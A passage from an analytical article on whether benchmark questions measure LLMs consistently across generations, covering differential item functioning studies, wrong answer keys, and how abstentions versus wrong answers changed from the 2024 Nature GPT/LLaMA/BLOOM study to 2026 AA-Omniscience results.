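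The high-DIF questions are not necessarily unfair, since a family may be better at a subject the benchmark is meant to cover. The ability adjustment should account for such differences, but Zheng and Yang do not claim it accounts for all of them. In five of the ten fits, the largest number of dimensions they could try predicted held-out answers best, although they chose a smaller number that did nearly as well. Some of what they label a family effect could therefore be ability that the equation did not capture.

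They tried to address this by replacing the low-DIF questions with others that tested nearly the same abilities. On MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BBH, they found close matches for less than 0.3% of the low-DIF test's scoring weight, so the check was inconclusive.

The results also don't identify a cause in training, because a family label combines the developer's choices with those of the people who fine-tune its models. No family gained from the low-DIF questions on every benchmark. The same Gemma models gained 2.0 points on MMLU and lost 0.5 on HellaSwag, which would be odd if one feature of Gemma's training made benchmarks generally too easy or too hard for them.

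### Model size and post-training in *AI Cartography*

Newer models are often larger, so showing that a generation has improved more than its size would predict requires an estimate of how much size contributes. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that this estimate is unstable when it comes from raw scores. The study analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose second version combines six benchmarks: BBH, MMLU-Pro, IFEval (following instructions that a program can check), MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning about stories).

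They used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a proposed set of underlying abilities can explain the correlations among answers. Of six proposals, they preferred a bifactor model, in which each answer depends on a general ability shared by all the benchmarks and on an ability specific to its benchmark. It predicted held-out answers well without being needlessly complicated.

None of the proposed structures fitted completely. Some pairs of questions stayed correlated after the analysis accounted for the abilities, and the more flexible structures could still fit well when Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled the questions among the benchmarks. A benchmark's name is therefore an incomplete guide to what its questions have in common. The leftover correlations also matter for DIF tests, because ordinary IRT assumes that a model's answers are independent once its ability is known.

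To see how steady the effect of size was, Hardy and colleagues estimated a slope, the rise in score for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters, and let it vary by benchmark, architecture, contributor (roughly, who submitted the model) and type of post-training. They defined the slope's reliability as

R = (average slope)² / [(average slope)² + variance of the slope across settings]

For raw scores, R was 0.53, so the slope's standard deviation across settings was about 94% of its average. If the slopes were normally distributed, larger models would score lower than smaller ones in about one setting in seven. For the general ability in the bifactor model, R was 0.97, so the standard deviation was about 18% of the average.

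The large gap between the two figures is partly due to how they are defined, and Hardy and colleagues caution that they are not directly exchangeable. The raw slope summarises six benchmarks that respond differently to size, and differences between benchmarks account for 30% of its instability. The bifactor model moves those differences into the benchmark-specific abilities, whose slopes are much less reliable (0.57 for MMLU-Pro, 0.39 for IFEval and 0.20 or less for the other four). The result therefore supports statements about how general ability rises with size, but not a size adjustment for a trend on GPQA or BBH alone.

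Contributors accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, compared with 4% for architecture and 2% for type of post-training. Hardy and colleagues think the contributor share reflects unrecorded choices about data, computing power and tuning. An analyst comparing two generations of models on a public leaderboard can't hold those choices constant, because the leaderboard doesn't list them.

Models tagged as instruction-tuned were estimated to be 1.82 units higher on the ability specific to IFEval and 1.03 units lower on the ability specific to MuSR, though the first estimate is much more reliable than the second. Hardy and colleagues suggest that there may be a trade-off between following instructions and flexible reasoning. Testing this would require an experiment, because these are observational differences among models that people chose to upload. If the trade-off exists, a model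 family that received more instruction tuning with each release could have a flat average across the six benchmarks while its abilities changed considerably.

Ranking the models by general ability instead of the leaderboard average changed the order more than Zheng and Yang's selection of questions did (a Kendall's τ of 0.66). About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% did. People usually draw a trend line through the best model of each period, and the top ranks depend most on how the analyst turns answers into a score.

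*AI Cartography* does not test measurement invariance. Its main statistical model gives each question the same difficulty and set of discriminations for all 4,000 AI models, so it would attribute the effects of a leak to the AI models' abilities.

### Student projects on drift between cohorts

The study closest to a DIF test across generations is *Benchmark Drift* (2026), Keao Xu's student project for Stanford University's AI measurement course, *CS 321M*. Xu divided 3,326 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard into four architecture families and four quarterly cohorts. Xu then fitted a version of the two-parameter model to average scores on subtasks, such as the 24 parts of BBH, rather than to single questions.

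On BBH, the order of the subtasks by difficulty was nearly the same for every pair of architectures, with rank correlations of .952 to .983. The order by discrimination, or how well a subtask separates strong from weak models, was less stable, at .634 to .933. On the leaderboard's seven hard mathematics subtasks, the difficulty and discrimination estimates were about equally stable. Xu attributes this contrast to BBH covering many different skills, which model families improve at unevenly, while the mathematics subtasks are more alike. Xu concludes that discrimination depends on both the architecture and the cohort, and that people choosing anchors for comparing generations should take this into account.

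A change in discrimination is non-uniform differential item functioning (DIF), so this is a reason for caution about trends on broad benchmarks, though the change is hard to convert into score points. The correlations compare architectures rather than quarters, and four quarters is a short period. Subtask averages can hide a leak of a few questions. Some of the drift may also be real progress on part of what BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) measures, because uneven improvement across skills can produce false DIF.

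Yiqing Liu wrote another student project on BBH for the same course. Zheng and Yang report its main finding, that selecting questions by their DIF changed the gap between Llama and Qwen models that were not used in the selection. Liu did not compare the selected questions with random sets of the same size and mix, so it is unclear how much of the change any shorter test would have produced.

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows four open release lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) through three successive generations each, on five fixed benchmarks of trustworthiness. With three prompt templates for each benchmark, this makes 180 evaluations and 36,000 scored answers. The average change in score from one generation to the next was well above what the researchers would expect if nothing had changed. They conclude that a developer should not carry a trust score over from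 one release to the next. Because the study tracks scores and not how the questions work, it does not show whether the models' trustworthiness changed or the meaning of the questions did.

### Translated questions, human test-takers and wrong answer keys

Three other lines of work use different groups, and each exposes a way for questions to mislead a trend.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) treated languages as the groups in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* They gave about 100 open models 250 school mathematics problems from the benchmark MGSM, each in 11 languages, and 400 questions from a multilingual version of MMLU, each in seven. The same models appear in every group, so if a question's relative difficulty for the whole pool differs between two languages, differences in training can explain this only through how well the models know each language.

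The study used as anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. With these anchors, an average of 48.3% of the tested mathematics problems and 31.8% of the MMLU questions showed significant DIF relative to English, with average shifts of 1.14 and 1.50 logits respectively. On ETS's delta scale, 1.14 logits is about 2.7, far above the boundary of 1.5 for large DIF. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU, at 69%. Discrimination was even less consistent across languages than difficulty.

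These shifts are surprisingly large for arithmetic problems whose content stayed the same. Dhar and colleagues trace the instability to particular questions rather than to whole languages, and suggest retranslating or removing those questions. On a benchmark that mixes languages, a generation of models trained on more Swahili could gain many points without improving at mathematics. The finding is also a reason for caution about leaked benchmarks, which developers and evaluators sometimes reword so that models won't have seen the exact questions. Rewording within English is a milder change than translation, but it may still change how difficult the questions are.

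Zheng and Yang also cite DIF research that compares people with chatbots. One such study compared human learners with six chatbots, an older and a newer one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam. Subject experts then examined the flagged questions to find which kinds of task the chatbots did unusually well or badly on. This is useful to a teacher who wants to know which exam questions a chatbot can answer, but it can't settle a question about generations, because it pools old and new chatbots in one group on the assumption that the questions work the same way for both.

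In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for benchmark items with wrong answer keys. They collected answers from 114 models released between 2023 and 2026 to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some benchmarks test factual or mathematical knowledge, and others test whether a model can pick the best of several replies to a user. To avoid counting near-copies, they left out models whose patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more with another model's.

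Their method fits each item twice. One fit assumes that an extremely able model would always match the answer key, and the other assumes that it never would. If the second fits the answers better, the item is suspect, because more able models agree with its key less often. GPT-5.4, weighing the opinions of several strong models, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspect items had wrong keys. That figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the method itself flags items on which strong models reject the key. Land and Bikel also inspected flagged items by hand and found recurring causes, including mistakes that later benchmarks had copied from earlier ones.

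A wrong answer key distorts an error trend even if it produces no DIF, as may happen when an older and a newer model of equal ability are equally likely to "miss" the question. The distortion grows as models improve. Suppose 3% of the keys on a benchmark are wrong and a new model truly errs on 2% of questions. Its published error rate would be about 5%, and most of its recorded errors would be correct answers. Halving its true error rate would lower the published rate by only about one percentage point.

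This study compared six reward models, which are trained to score other models' answers, usually for use in reinforcement learning, with the rest of the models. Most of the reward models agreed with the wrong keys about as often as other models did. The exception was Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which agreed with 78% of the detected wrong keys on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel consider whether its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks or its developer may have tuned it too closely to them, but it isn't possible to tell which from the answers alone.

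This suggests a check for leaked questions that would suit frontier models, because it works on one model at a time. Ability is a poor explanation for reproducing a benchmark's mistakes, though it could explain an unusually good result on suspect questions. If a new release matched far more of the wrong answers in a benchmark's key than its predecessor did, its gain on the rest of that benchmark would deserve less trust. Low agreement with those wrong answers would be weaker evidence that nothing leaked, since a model that has seen the questions may still work out the right answers.

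### Open models, binary scores and missing abstentions

Most of these data come from open models. Zheng and Yang used answers from a collection published in 2025, so their data include no frontier model from 2026. Dhar and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The exception is Land and Bikel's panel, which ranges from a model with 0.8 billion parameters to frontier models.

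*RankLLM* estimated question difficulties from open-weight models alone and from a pool that also included proprietary models. The two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of 0.96, although having the open models in both pools pushes the correlation up. Open models are probably good enough to estimate roughly how hard a question is, but they can't show that it stayed equally hard for a particular frontier release.

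A more serious limit for reliability trends is that the records show only whether each answer was correct. The response matrices that Zheng and Yang used have a 1 for a correct answer and a 0 otherwise, so an abstention, a wrong answer and a reply that the grading program could not read would all be a 0. The analyses by Land and Bikel and by Dhar and colleagues also sort answers into correct and incorrect. Such data can be used to test whether questions measure knowledge in the same way for two groups, assuming both are about equally willing to answer, but not whether a change in the error rate came from knowledge or from the answering threshold.

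Some benchmarks measure whether a model declines requests for safety reasons. Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, used a method called BenchMIRT to study what benchmarks measure, based on results from 100 open-weight models. The method compares questions and benchmarks within one pool of models rather than comparing groups of models, and it identified two abilities, safety and general reasoning. In HarmBench, a set of requests that a safe model should refuse, requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics were much less closely related to safety than requests for help spreading malware. A developer who trained a new generation of a model to withhold lyrics could therefore raise its HarmBench score with little change in its safety ability. The same problem could arise with a set of abstention questions that mixed unknowable facts, false premises and sensitive topics.

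None of these studies tests whether abstention questions work the same way across generations, and research on item drift between generations does not appear to test this either. Public leaderboards list thousands of models, though many are related, so a shortage of models is not the only obstacle. A first test would require a leaderboard that keeps each model's full answers, records abstentions separately from errors, and gives every model the same explicit permission to say "I don't know".

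## The 2024 comparison of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models

Public leaderboards usually group abstentions with errors, so evidence about abstention has to come from studies that graded the two separately. The best known is Zhou and colleagues' comparison of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models, published in *Nature* in September 2024. They concluded that larger and more instructable models had become less reliable, partly because later models gave wrong answers to questions that earlier ones had avoided.

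The study is dated, since its newest models are from 2023 and some later models abstain often. For example, gpt-5-thinking-mini left about half of SimpleQA unanswered. The study still matters because many people took it to show that training had made models less willing to admit ignorance, and its three-way grading lets readers check that interpretation.

### Thirty-two models and five sets of tasks

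Zhou and colleagues tested ten GPT models, ten LLaMA models and twelve BLOOM models. The oldest were the four original GPT-3 models from 2020, and the newest included two versions of GPT-4 from 2023. Zhou and colleagues call base models "raw" and post-trained models "shaped-up". They gave each model about 9,300 questions.

| Task set | Task | Questions | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits | 3,142 | Number of carries |
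| Anagram | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | Number of letters |
| Locality | Name the largest city within a given distance of another city | 2,341 | How little known the city is |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | About 1,540 | Human ratings |
| Transforms | Reformat or edit supplied information | 730 | Length of the input and output, and the number of edits between them |

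The researchers asked every question in 15 wordings, taken or adapted from textbooks, exams, scientific papers and the internet. They used no system prompt and set the models to always choose the most probable next token. This produced about 4.2 million answers, too many to mark by hand, so the researchers wrote rules that classified each answer as correct, avoidant or incorrect by searching its text for common patterns.

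The researchers also ran two studies with people. In the first, participants judged how hard the questions were and tried to solve some. The researchers used these judgements to convert each measure of difficulty to a score from 0 to 100, equal to the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and adding a 22-digit number to a 20-digit one scores 99. In the second study, participants marked models' answers as correct, avoidant or incorrect, or said they were unsure.

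### How errors replaced avoidance

The share of correct answers rose in all three families as models became larger and had more post-training. In the GPT family, avoidance dropped steeply between GPT-3 ada, the smallest model, and text-davinci-003, and wrong answers replaced much of it. Avoidance then rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared with GPT-4. The LLaMA models changed in the same way, but less sharply.

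Zhou and colleagues summarise this with the share i/(a + i), listed in the earlier table as the hallucination rate. They call it "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. It rose strongly with the computing power used in training. That rise alone would be weak evidence, because the denominator shrinks as models learn more. However, the plain error rate, i, also rose considerably with computing power among raw models, and it was much higher in shaped-up models than in raw ones.

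Guessing can produce part of this pattern on the science questions, most of which offer four options. If a model that used to avoid 100 four-option questions starts to guess at random, it will get about 25 right and 75 wrong. Its accuracy and error rate both rise, though it has learned no science. To allow for this, the researchers discount a quarter of the non-avoidant answers when they judge accuracy on science.

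They also checked whether models avoided hard questions more often than easy ones, as a cautious person would, but in most cases the models did not. The last three GPT models showed weak correlations between difficulty and avoidance on anagrams, cities and science, and a few LLaMA models did on anagrams and science. Elsewhere, avoidance stayed flat or stopped rising while errors became more frequent. There was no safe range of difficulty where a model was always right or always declined to answer.

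### Unusable text and deliberate refusals

The avoidant category included two kinds of output. The first was refusals on the grounds that the model lacks the knowledge or should not answer. The second was text that contains no answer at all, as when a raw model follows a request to add two numbers with more requests of the same kind. Zhou and colleagues call this second kind non-conforming and report that raw models tended to produce it. In shaped-up models, they found a shift towards "epistemic" avoidance, meaning refusals for lack of knowledge.

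An invented pair of models shows how much this matters. Each faces 100 questions.

| Outcome | Raw model | Shaped-up model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 55 |
| Unusable text | 38 | 2 |
| Deliberate refusal | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong | 30 | 37 |

The same answers can suggest that training made the model more or less willing to decline, depending on whether unusable text counts as avoidance alongside refusals. If it does, avoidance falls from 40 in the raw model to 8 in the shaped-up one, and the share of wrong answers among failures, i/(a + i), rises from 43% to 82%. If unusable text is left out, the shaped-up model refuses three times as often as the raw one, and the share of wrong answers among failures falls from 94% to 86%.

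In invariance testing, this is a failure at the configural level, the lowest of the four. Raw models give avoidant responses mainly when they don't treat the prompt as a question to be answered, whereas shaped-up models give them mainly when they decline to answer. Choosing better anchor questions can't fix this, because the avoidant category reflects a different construct in each group.

Zhou and colleagues found that the raw GPT models and all the LLaMA models were highly sensitive to how a question was phrased, even for sums. Some raw models could answer certain easy questions only when the prompt was carefully chosen. Their avoidance was therefore partly due to prompts that did not suit them, and their accuracy scores understated what they could do.

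*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) provides independent evidence on what models do when they lack the knowledge to answer. The researchers asked for lists of facts, often more than exist, and sorted each item as correct, repeated or hallucinated. Their main comparison used Pythia, eight sizes of base model trained on the same data. Small models repeated the same facts over and over, while larger ones repeated less and gave more facts, both correct and invented. When the researchers asked about people who don't exist, the share of invented facts rose from about 15% in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, and none of these models abstained.

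The Pythia results may help explain why errors rose among raw models. Larger Pythia models repeated themselves less than smaller ones, which had not tended to abstain. The same could be true of the raw GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models, with larger ones repeating themselves less and so producing more text that counts as an answer.

Ivgi and colleagues treat repetition as something models fall back on when uncertain. If they are right, a raw model's unusable text is a crude sign that it did not know the answer, and a grader who discarded all such text as a formatting problem would lose that information. But if uncertainty had caused most of the unusable text in the *Nature* study, avoidance in the raw models should have risen clearly with difficulty, and it did not.

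Deliberate refusal also appears to have its own mechanism inside a model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined three models and found that, in two of them, activity along a single direction in the late layers was enough to make a reply open with a refusal. These models are much newer than those in the *Nature* study, but the finding is still a reason to count refusals separately from rambling, which need not involve such a mechanism.

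### What survives regrouping

Part of the claim about refusals holds regardless of how many avoidant answers count as refusals. GPT-4 avoided almost no questions, so it can't have refused often. It also got many hard questions wrong, so it had many chances to refuse. Under these prompts, which did not mention the option of declining, GPT-4 plainly answered when it should not have.

The comparison between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 is also fairly sound. Both models had extensive post-training and rarely rambled, so avoidance probably fell because GPT-4 refused less often. GPT-4 knew more, so it had somewhat fewer questions to refuse, but that is unlikely to explain why avoidance nearly vanished.

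The comparison with GPT-3 is the weak one, because most of the raw GPT-3 models' avoidance was unusable text. Concluding that GPT-4 was less disposed to abstain than those models would require knowing how often they deliberately declined to answer. If they almost never did, GPT-4 never acquired a tendency to abstain, rather than losing one.

Much of the public discussion missed this difference. Desmarais (2024), in *New AI models are more likely to give a wrong answer*, wrote in Euronews that earlier models would say they could not find an answer or needed more information. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers* contrasted wrong answers with saying "I don't know". Even Moros-Daval (2025), in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, a follow-up by one of the study's researchers, describes task avoidance as the tendency to refuse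 or hedge on hard questions, which fits the shaped-up models but leaves out most of what the raw models did.

According to Ecosyste.ms' *llm-reliability*, a listing of the project's online repository, the researchers released their grading rules along with every query and its grade, so anyone could count refusals and unusable text separately for all 32 models and see which of the two fell. A full test of the disposition to decline would also need new runs that give every model the same explicit permission to do so, and a comparison that accounts for differences in knowledge.

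### The case for counting unusable text as avoidance

Zhou and colleagues analysed the types of avoidance and called the move towards epistemic refusals a positive trend. They also found that it was inconsistent across models and could not make up for the general fall in avoidance. This is correct for total avoidance. The extra refusals replaced only a small part of the unusable text that had disappeared, and wrong answers replaced much of the rest.

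Their broader defence is that reliability should be judged from the user's side. Someone who asks for a sum and gets a paragraph of nonsense knows at once that the model has failed, while someone who gets a neat but wrong number may act on it. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the older model's nonsense came from caution or incompetence, because it misled nobody.

In the second human study, participants often marked incorrect answers as correct, even on questions they recognised as hard and even though they could say they were unsure. Such mistakes were rare enough to ignore only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams, where checking an answer is simple. People who relied on their own checking were therefore worse off when models produced plausible errors instead of unusable text.

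Whether users ended up worse off overall depends on how much an error harms them. In the invented example, the shaped-up model gives 25 more correct answers and 7 more wrong ones per hundred questions. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L points, the raw model is the better choice only when L is above 25/7, or about 3.6. A student checking a crossword would therefore prefer the shaped-up model, but a pharmacist might not.

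The claim about behaviour therefore still holds for people who typed plain requests. When asked these questions in ordinary language, later models gave plausible wrong answers more often than the raw models did. Developers who used the raw models would have experienced the change differently, because they commonly showed the models a few worked examples first, which reduces rambling.

### What the paired models isolate

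Zhou and colleagues compared nine pairs of models, each a raw and a shaped-up version with the same pre-training, to separate the effect of post-training from that of scale. Three pairs come from LLaMA 2 and six from BLOOM, whose shaped-up versions are called BLOOMz. The shaped-up versions avoided questions much less often and gave wrong answers much more often, so post-training can produce this change without an increase in model size.

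The models in each pair are closely matched. The LLaMA 2 chat models are listed with the same training text and computing power as their base versions. BLOOMz training added between 0.5 and 8.4 billion tokens to the roughly 350 billion used in pre-training, an increase of at most 2.4%. The GPT family has no such pairs.

The LLaMA and BLOOM families had quite different post-training. Meta trained the LLaMA 2 chat models with human feedback and several safety steps. BLOOMz had only multitask fine-tuning, or further training on many kinds of task written as instructions, and the study lists no alignment step for it. The researchers suggest that post-training has usually penalised answers that hedge or look uncertain. That may explain part of the change in LLaMA 2, but it fits BLOOMz poorly, because no human raters judged its answers during training. Both methods taught models to reply to instructions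 in the expected form, which would turn unusable text into right and wrong answers regardless of any change in the models' caution.

The test setup differed slightly within pairs. The researchers ran the LLaMA 2 base models through a commercial service and the chat models on their own machines, and they had to compress the weights of BLOOMz to fit it on one machine. Ivgi and colleagues excluded Llama 2 13b from their study because the copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face performed so badly that they suspected a faulty upload. The base version in the *Nature* study came from a different service, which may or may not have used the same files. These differences could obscure a small effect, but they are unlikely to have produced a large one in both families.

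Limits on reply length could also cause false avoidance, since a reply cut off too early contains no answer. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 could write up to 1,000 tokens, while the other models were limited to between 72 and 384 on most tasks. Zhou and colleagues set the limits so that about 99% of replies had room for the answer, so cut-off replies are a minor factor.

The pairs show the effects of post-training as it was done in 2022 and 2023, but developers later used it differently. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* notes that Llama 3's post-training included a stage where Meta generated refusals for questions the model had answered confidently but wrongly. Such training is designed to make a model deliberately abstain more often, so the finding that post-training reduces avoidance holds only for particular training methods.

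### Human expectations as a yardstick

One of the study's strengths is that its difficulty scale ranks questions in a fixed order that doesn't depend on how GPT, LLaMA or BLOOM answer them. The researchers built the scale from measures such as the number of carries in a sum, calibrated against human expectations, whereas IRT difficulties are calculated from the models' own answers.

Leaked test questions are also unlikely to explain the results. The researchers created the addition, anagram and city questions and some of the transforms themselves, and released them only in encrypted files. The graduate-level science questions come from GPQA, which appeared in November 2023, five months after OpenAI built the newer of the two GPT-4 versions. The basic science questions, however, had been public since 2018 and could have been in training data.

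Using this measure, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones, even where there was room to improve. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest level of difficulty, after correcting for guessing on science questions. *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* (2024), the Universitat Politècnica de València's press release on the study, contrasts these results with a 2022 prediction by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that the mismatch between human expectations and model performance might diminish over time.

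The uneven progress is a reason for caution about measuring the models with a single ability score. Suppose ability rises by one unit on a test whose questions all have discrimination 1. A question the older model got right 80% of the time would rise to 92%, and one it got right 20% of the time would rise to 40%. If the hard questions improve and the easy ones don't, a change in one ability can't explain the result while the questions' difficulty and discrimination stay the same. Either the easy questions depend on something else, such as careful handling of letters or instructions, or the questions have shifted in difficulty relative to one another.

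We can't tell from human difficulty which of these happened, because it measures only how hard people expect a question to be. The same question could still be hard for two generations of models for different reasons. For instance, language models process text in word pieces rather than letters, so a short anagram may be hard for them for a reason that doesn't apply to people.

Some tasks also have few questions at the easy end of the scale. Most participants were not experts, and few people can name the largest city near a small town in Spain. The study's three example city questions score 92, 93 and almost 100. The researchers advise caution about small differences between scores, because they derived the scores by fitting a curve to people's estimates.

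### Expert reactions and later models

Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected responses from four Spanish academics on the day of publication. They generally praised the work. Josep Curto called it rigorous but noted the lack of expert participants. Andreas Kaltenbrunner objected to the choice of tasks, since anagrams, long sums and questions about nearby cities are unusually hard for language models and few people use the models for them. This limits how far the error rates apply to everyday use, but it affects the comparison between models less, because they faced the same tasks. None of the four asked what the avoidant category contained.

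Critics mainly complained that the study was dated. Pablo Haya noted that *Nature* had received the paper in June 2023, more than a year before publishing it. He thought the conclusions would probably extend to GPT-4o and Llama 3, which were built much like their predecessors, but not to OpenAI's o1 series, which was trained to reason before answering. When he tried example prompts from the paper on o1-preview, it did markedly better on problems that GPT-4 had failed.

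Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues maintained that newer models still had the problem. Their online document presents dozens of examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In one, o1-preview unscrambles the 19 letters of "electroluminescence" but turns "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". To examine whether models decline to answer tasks they cannot do, the researchers drew at random from the hardest 1% of tasks, and they show all four models giving wrong answers. The two o1 models often spent between 50 and more than 140 seconds on a task before getting it wrong.

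These examples are compatible with Haya's test, because a model can solve many problems that its predecessor failed and still make some absurd mistakes. But Zhou and colleagues call their examples anecdotal, and a selection of failures can't show how often a model fails or declines to answer. They also tested three of the four models through the companies' chat websites, which may add their own instructions, while the original study used none. The examples show that the problems still existed in late 2024, but not whether they had become more or less common.

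Later research has not found that larger models always abstain less. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about concepts that do not exist, so any substantive answer is an error and differences in what the models know matter less. In the Qwen 3 family, abstention generally improved with size up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion version hallucinated far more. The largest Llama 3 model tested, at 70 billion parameters, also did much worse than smaller ones. Extra training on a specialist field had no consistent effect. MedGemma, a medical model, abstained better than the Gemma 3 model it was built from, while specialist versions of Mistral hallucinated more than their base model.

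*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) later defended the broader thesis using different measures. It argues that larger models are less reliable because their answers deteriorate more as they go on. Measured against a stronger reference model, the gap in knowledge at the start of a response shrank by a factor of up to seven as models got larger, but the loss of knowledge within the response grew by a factor of up to 39. This finding concerns how mistakes build up in long answers, so even if it is right, it doesn't show whether GPT-4 was less willing than GPT-3 to decline a short question.

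## Abstention and error across successive releases in 2025 and 2026

Some records made since Zhou and colleagues' study cover the models people use now and count abstentions separately from errors. But between some of the releases they compare, the questions or the grader changed, or a different model gave some of the answers, which weakens those comparisons.

### How AA-Omniscience sorts answers

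The questions in AA-Omniscience, the factual benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, have short, exact answers, such as a date, a name or a number. Models answer without web search or other tools, and a second language model grades the replies.

Jackson and colleagues' grading instructions count a reply as not attempted if the model says it doesn't know and then suggests two names, even when one of the names is right. This rule could affect trends across releases, because a developer could turn some errors into abstentions by training a model to open with a disclaimer, even though users would still see the same guesses.

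### Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.2

In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led the benchmark with an index (correct minus wrong answers) of 4.8, answering 36% of questions correctly. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an index of 67 and 79% correct. Subtracting the index from the accuracy gives the error rate, which fell from about 31% to 12%. But the hallucination rate rose from 48% to about 57%, though the published figures for Fable 5.2 are rounded, so its true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

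The table includes two releases in between, for which Artificial Analysis (2026) reported both accuracy and hallucination rate.

| Model | Question set | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
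| Claude Fable 5.2 | Revised | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 31 to 12. The hallucination rate is wrong answers divided by all failures, and failures fell even faster, from 64 to 21, so the rate rose. Users asking similar questions will see far fewer wrong answers from the newer model. But when it lacks the answer, it is somewhat more likely than the older model to give a wrong one.

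Part of the difference could come from how readily the two models answer. Claude 4.1 Opus gave a right or wrong answer to 67% of the questions and Fable 5.2 to 91%. If Fable 5.2 had withheld answers at random until it also answered 67%, it would have had about 58% correct and 9% wrong, still much better than Claude 4.1 Opus's 36% and 31%. The gain in accuracy is also too large for a lower answering threshold alone to explain. Even if Claude 4.1 Opus had correctly answered every question that it declined or answered only partly, it would have scored 69%, ten points below Fable 5.2.

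These calculations treat the two question sets as equivalent, but Artificial Analysis had removed saturated questions by the time it tested Fable 5.2. Most models score lower on the revised set, so this change probably makes the improvement look smaller than it was.

The way Jackson and colleagues chose the original questions has the opposite effect. They tested candidate questions on models from many frontier laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough, which puts those models at a disadvantage. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 candidate questions, 45 of them the same. If the benchmark keeps only the 40 questions that the first model fails, the first scores zero and the second scores 38%, although both know the same number of answers. The actual filter was milder, but some of the gain since 2025 may come from testing new models on questions chosen to be hard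 for older ones.

Leaked questions are a less likely explanation. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, the average index was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so publication does not seem to have made questions easier. A leak could still have affected a single model without being visible in this average.

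### Changes of grader

The original grader was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. By the summer of 2026, Artificial Analysis was using Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and in August it switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It reported that most models' scores on its overall Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, but that index combines nine evaluations, so a larger change in one of them could go unnoticed.

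Claude Fable 5 had an AA-Omniscience index of 40 when Artificial Analysis (2026) covered its launch in June, and 43 on the Jackson and colleagues leaderboard after the August change. The discrepancy is larger for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gave its hallucination rate as 50%, but the later leaderboard lists 61% accuracy and an index of 37, which implies a rate of about 62%. The new grader may be the reason, or the two figures may come from different effort settings, which control how long a model reasons before answering. Either way, the 12-point gap is larger than the difference between many successive releases.

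### Different directions at different developers

Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 make a cleaner comparison than the pair a year apart, because both answered the original questions. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, correct and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 percentage points, abstentions and partly correct answers together fell by 3.6 points, and the index stayed level.

Fable 5.1 could have produced this result with no gain in knowledge if a lower answering threshold led it to answer a few more questions on which it had an even chance of being right. Anthropic might also have added some knowledge and some new errors. The totals are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

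Opus 5 followed a similar pattern. The Decoder reports that it scored 7 points higher on the index than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but that its hallucination rate rose by 14 points.

The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell on the same questions. In 2025, GPT-5 at its high effort setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% incorrectly. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had an index of 44 on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, one point above Fable 5.1. Its accuracy was not among the three highest, so that accuracy was at most about 65%. This puts its error rate at no more than 22% and its hallucination rate at no more than about 63%.

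Google's models seem to have changed the most. When the benchmark launched, Jackson and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate was more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which implies a rate of roughly 80% or higher. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate on the revised questions is 4%. The revision could not plausibly account for a difference this large, so Google's newer model almost certainly declines far more of the questions it can't answer.

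A model that knows little can still have a low hallucination rate. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about one billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the original questions in August and September 2026, at 1%. A model that small probably knows few of the answers, and it reached 1% by declining nearly all the other questions.

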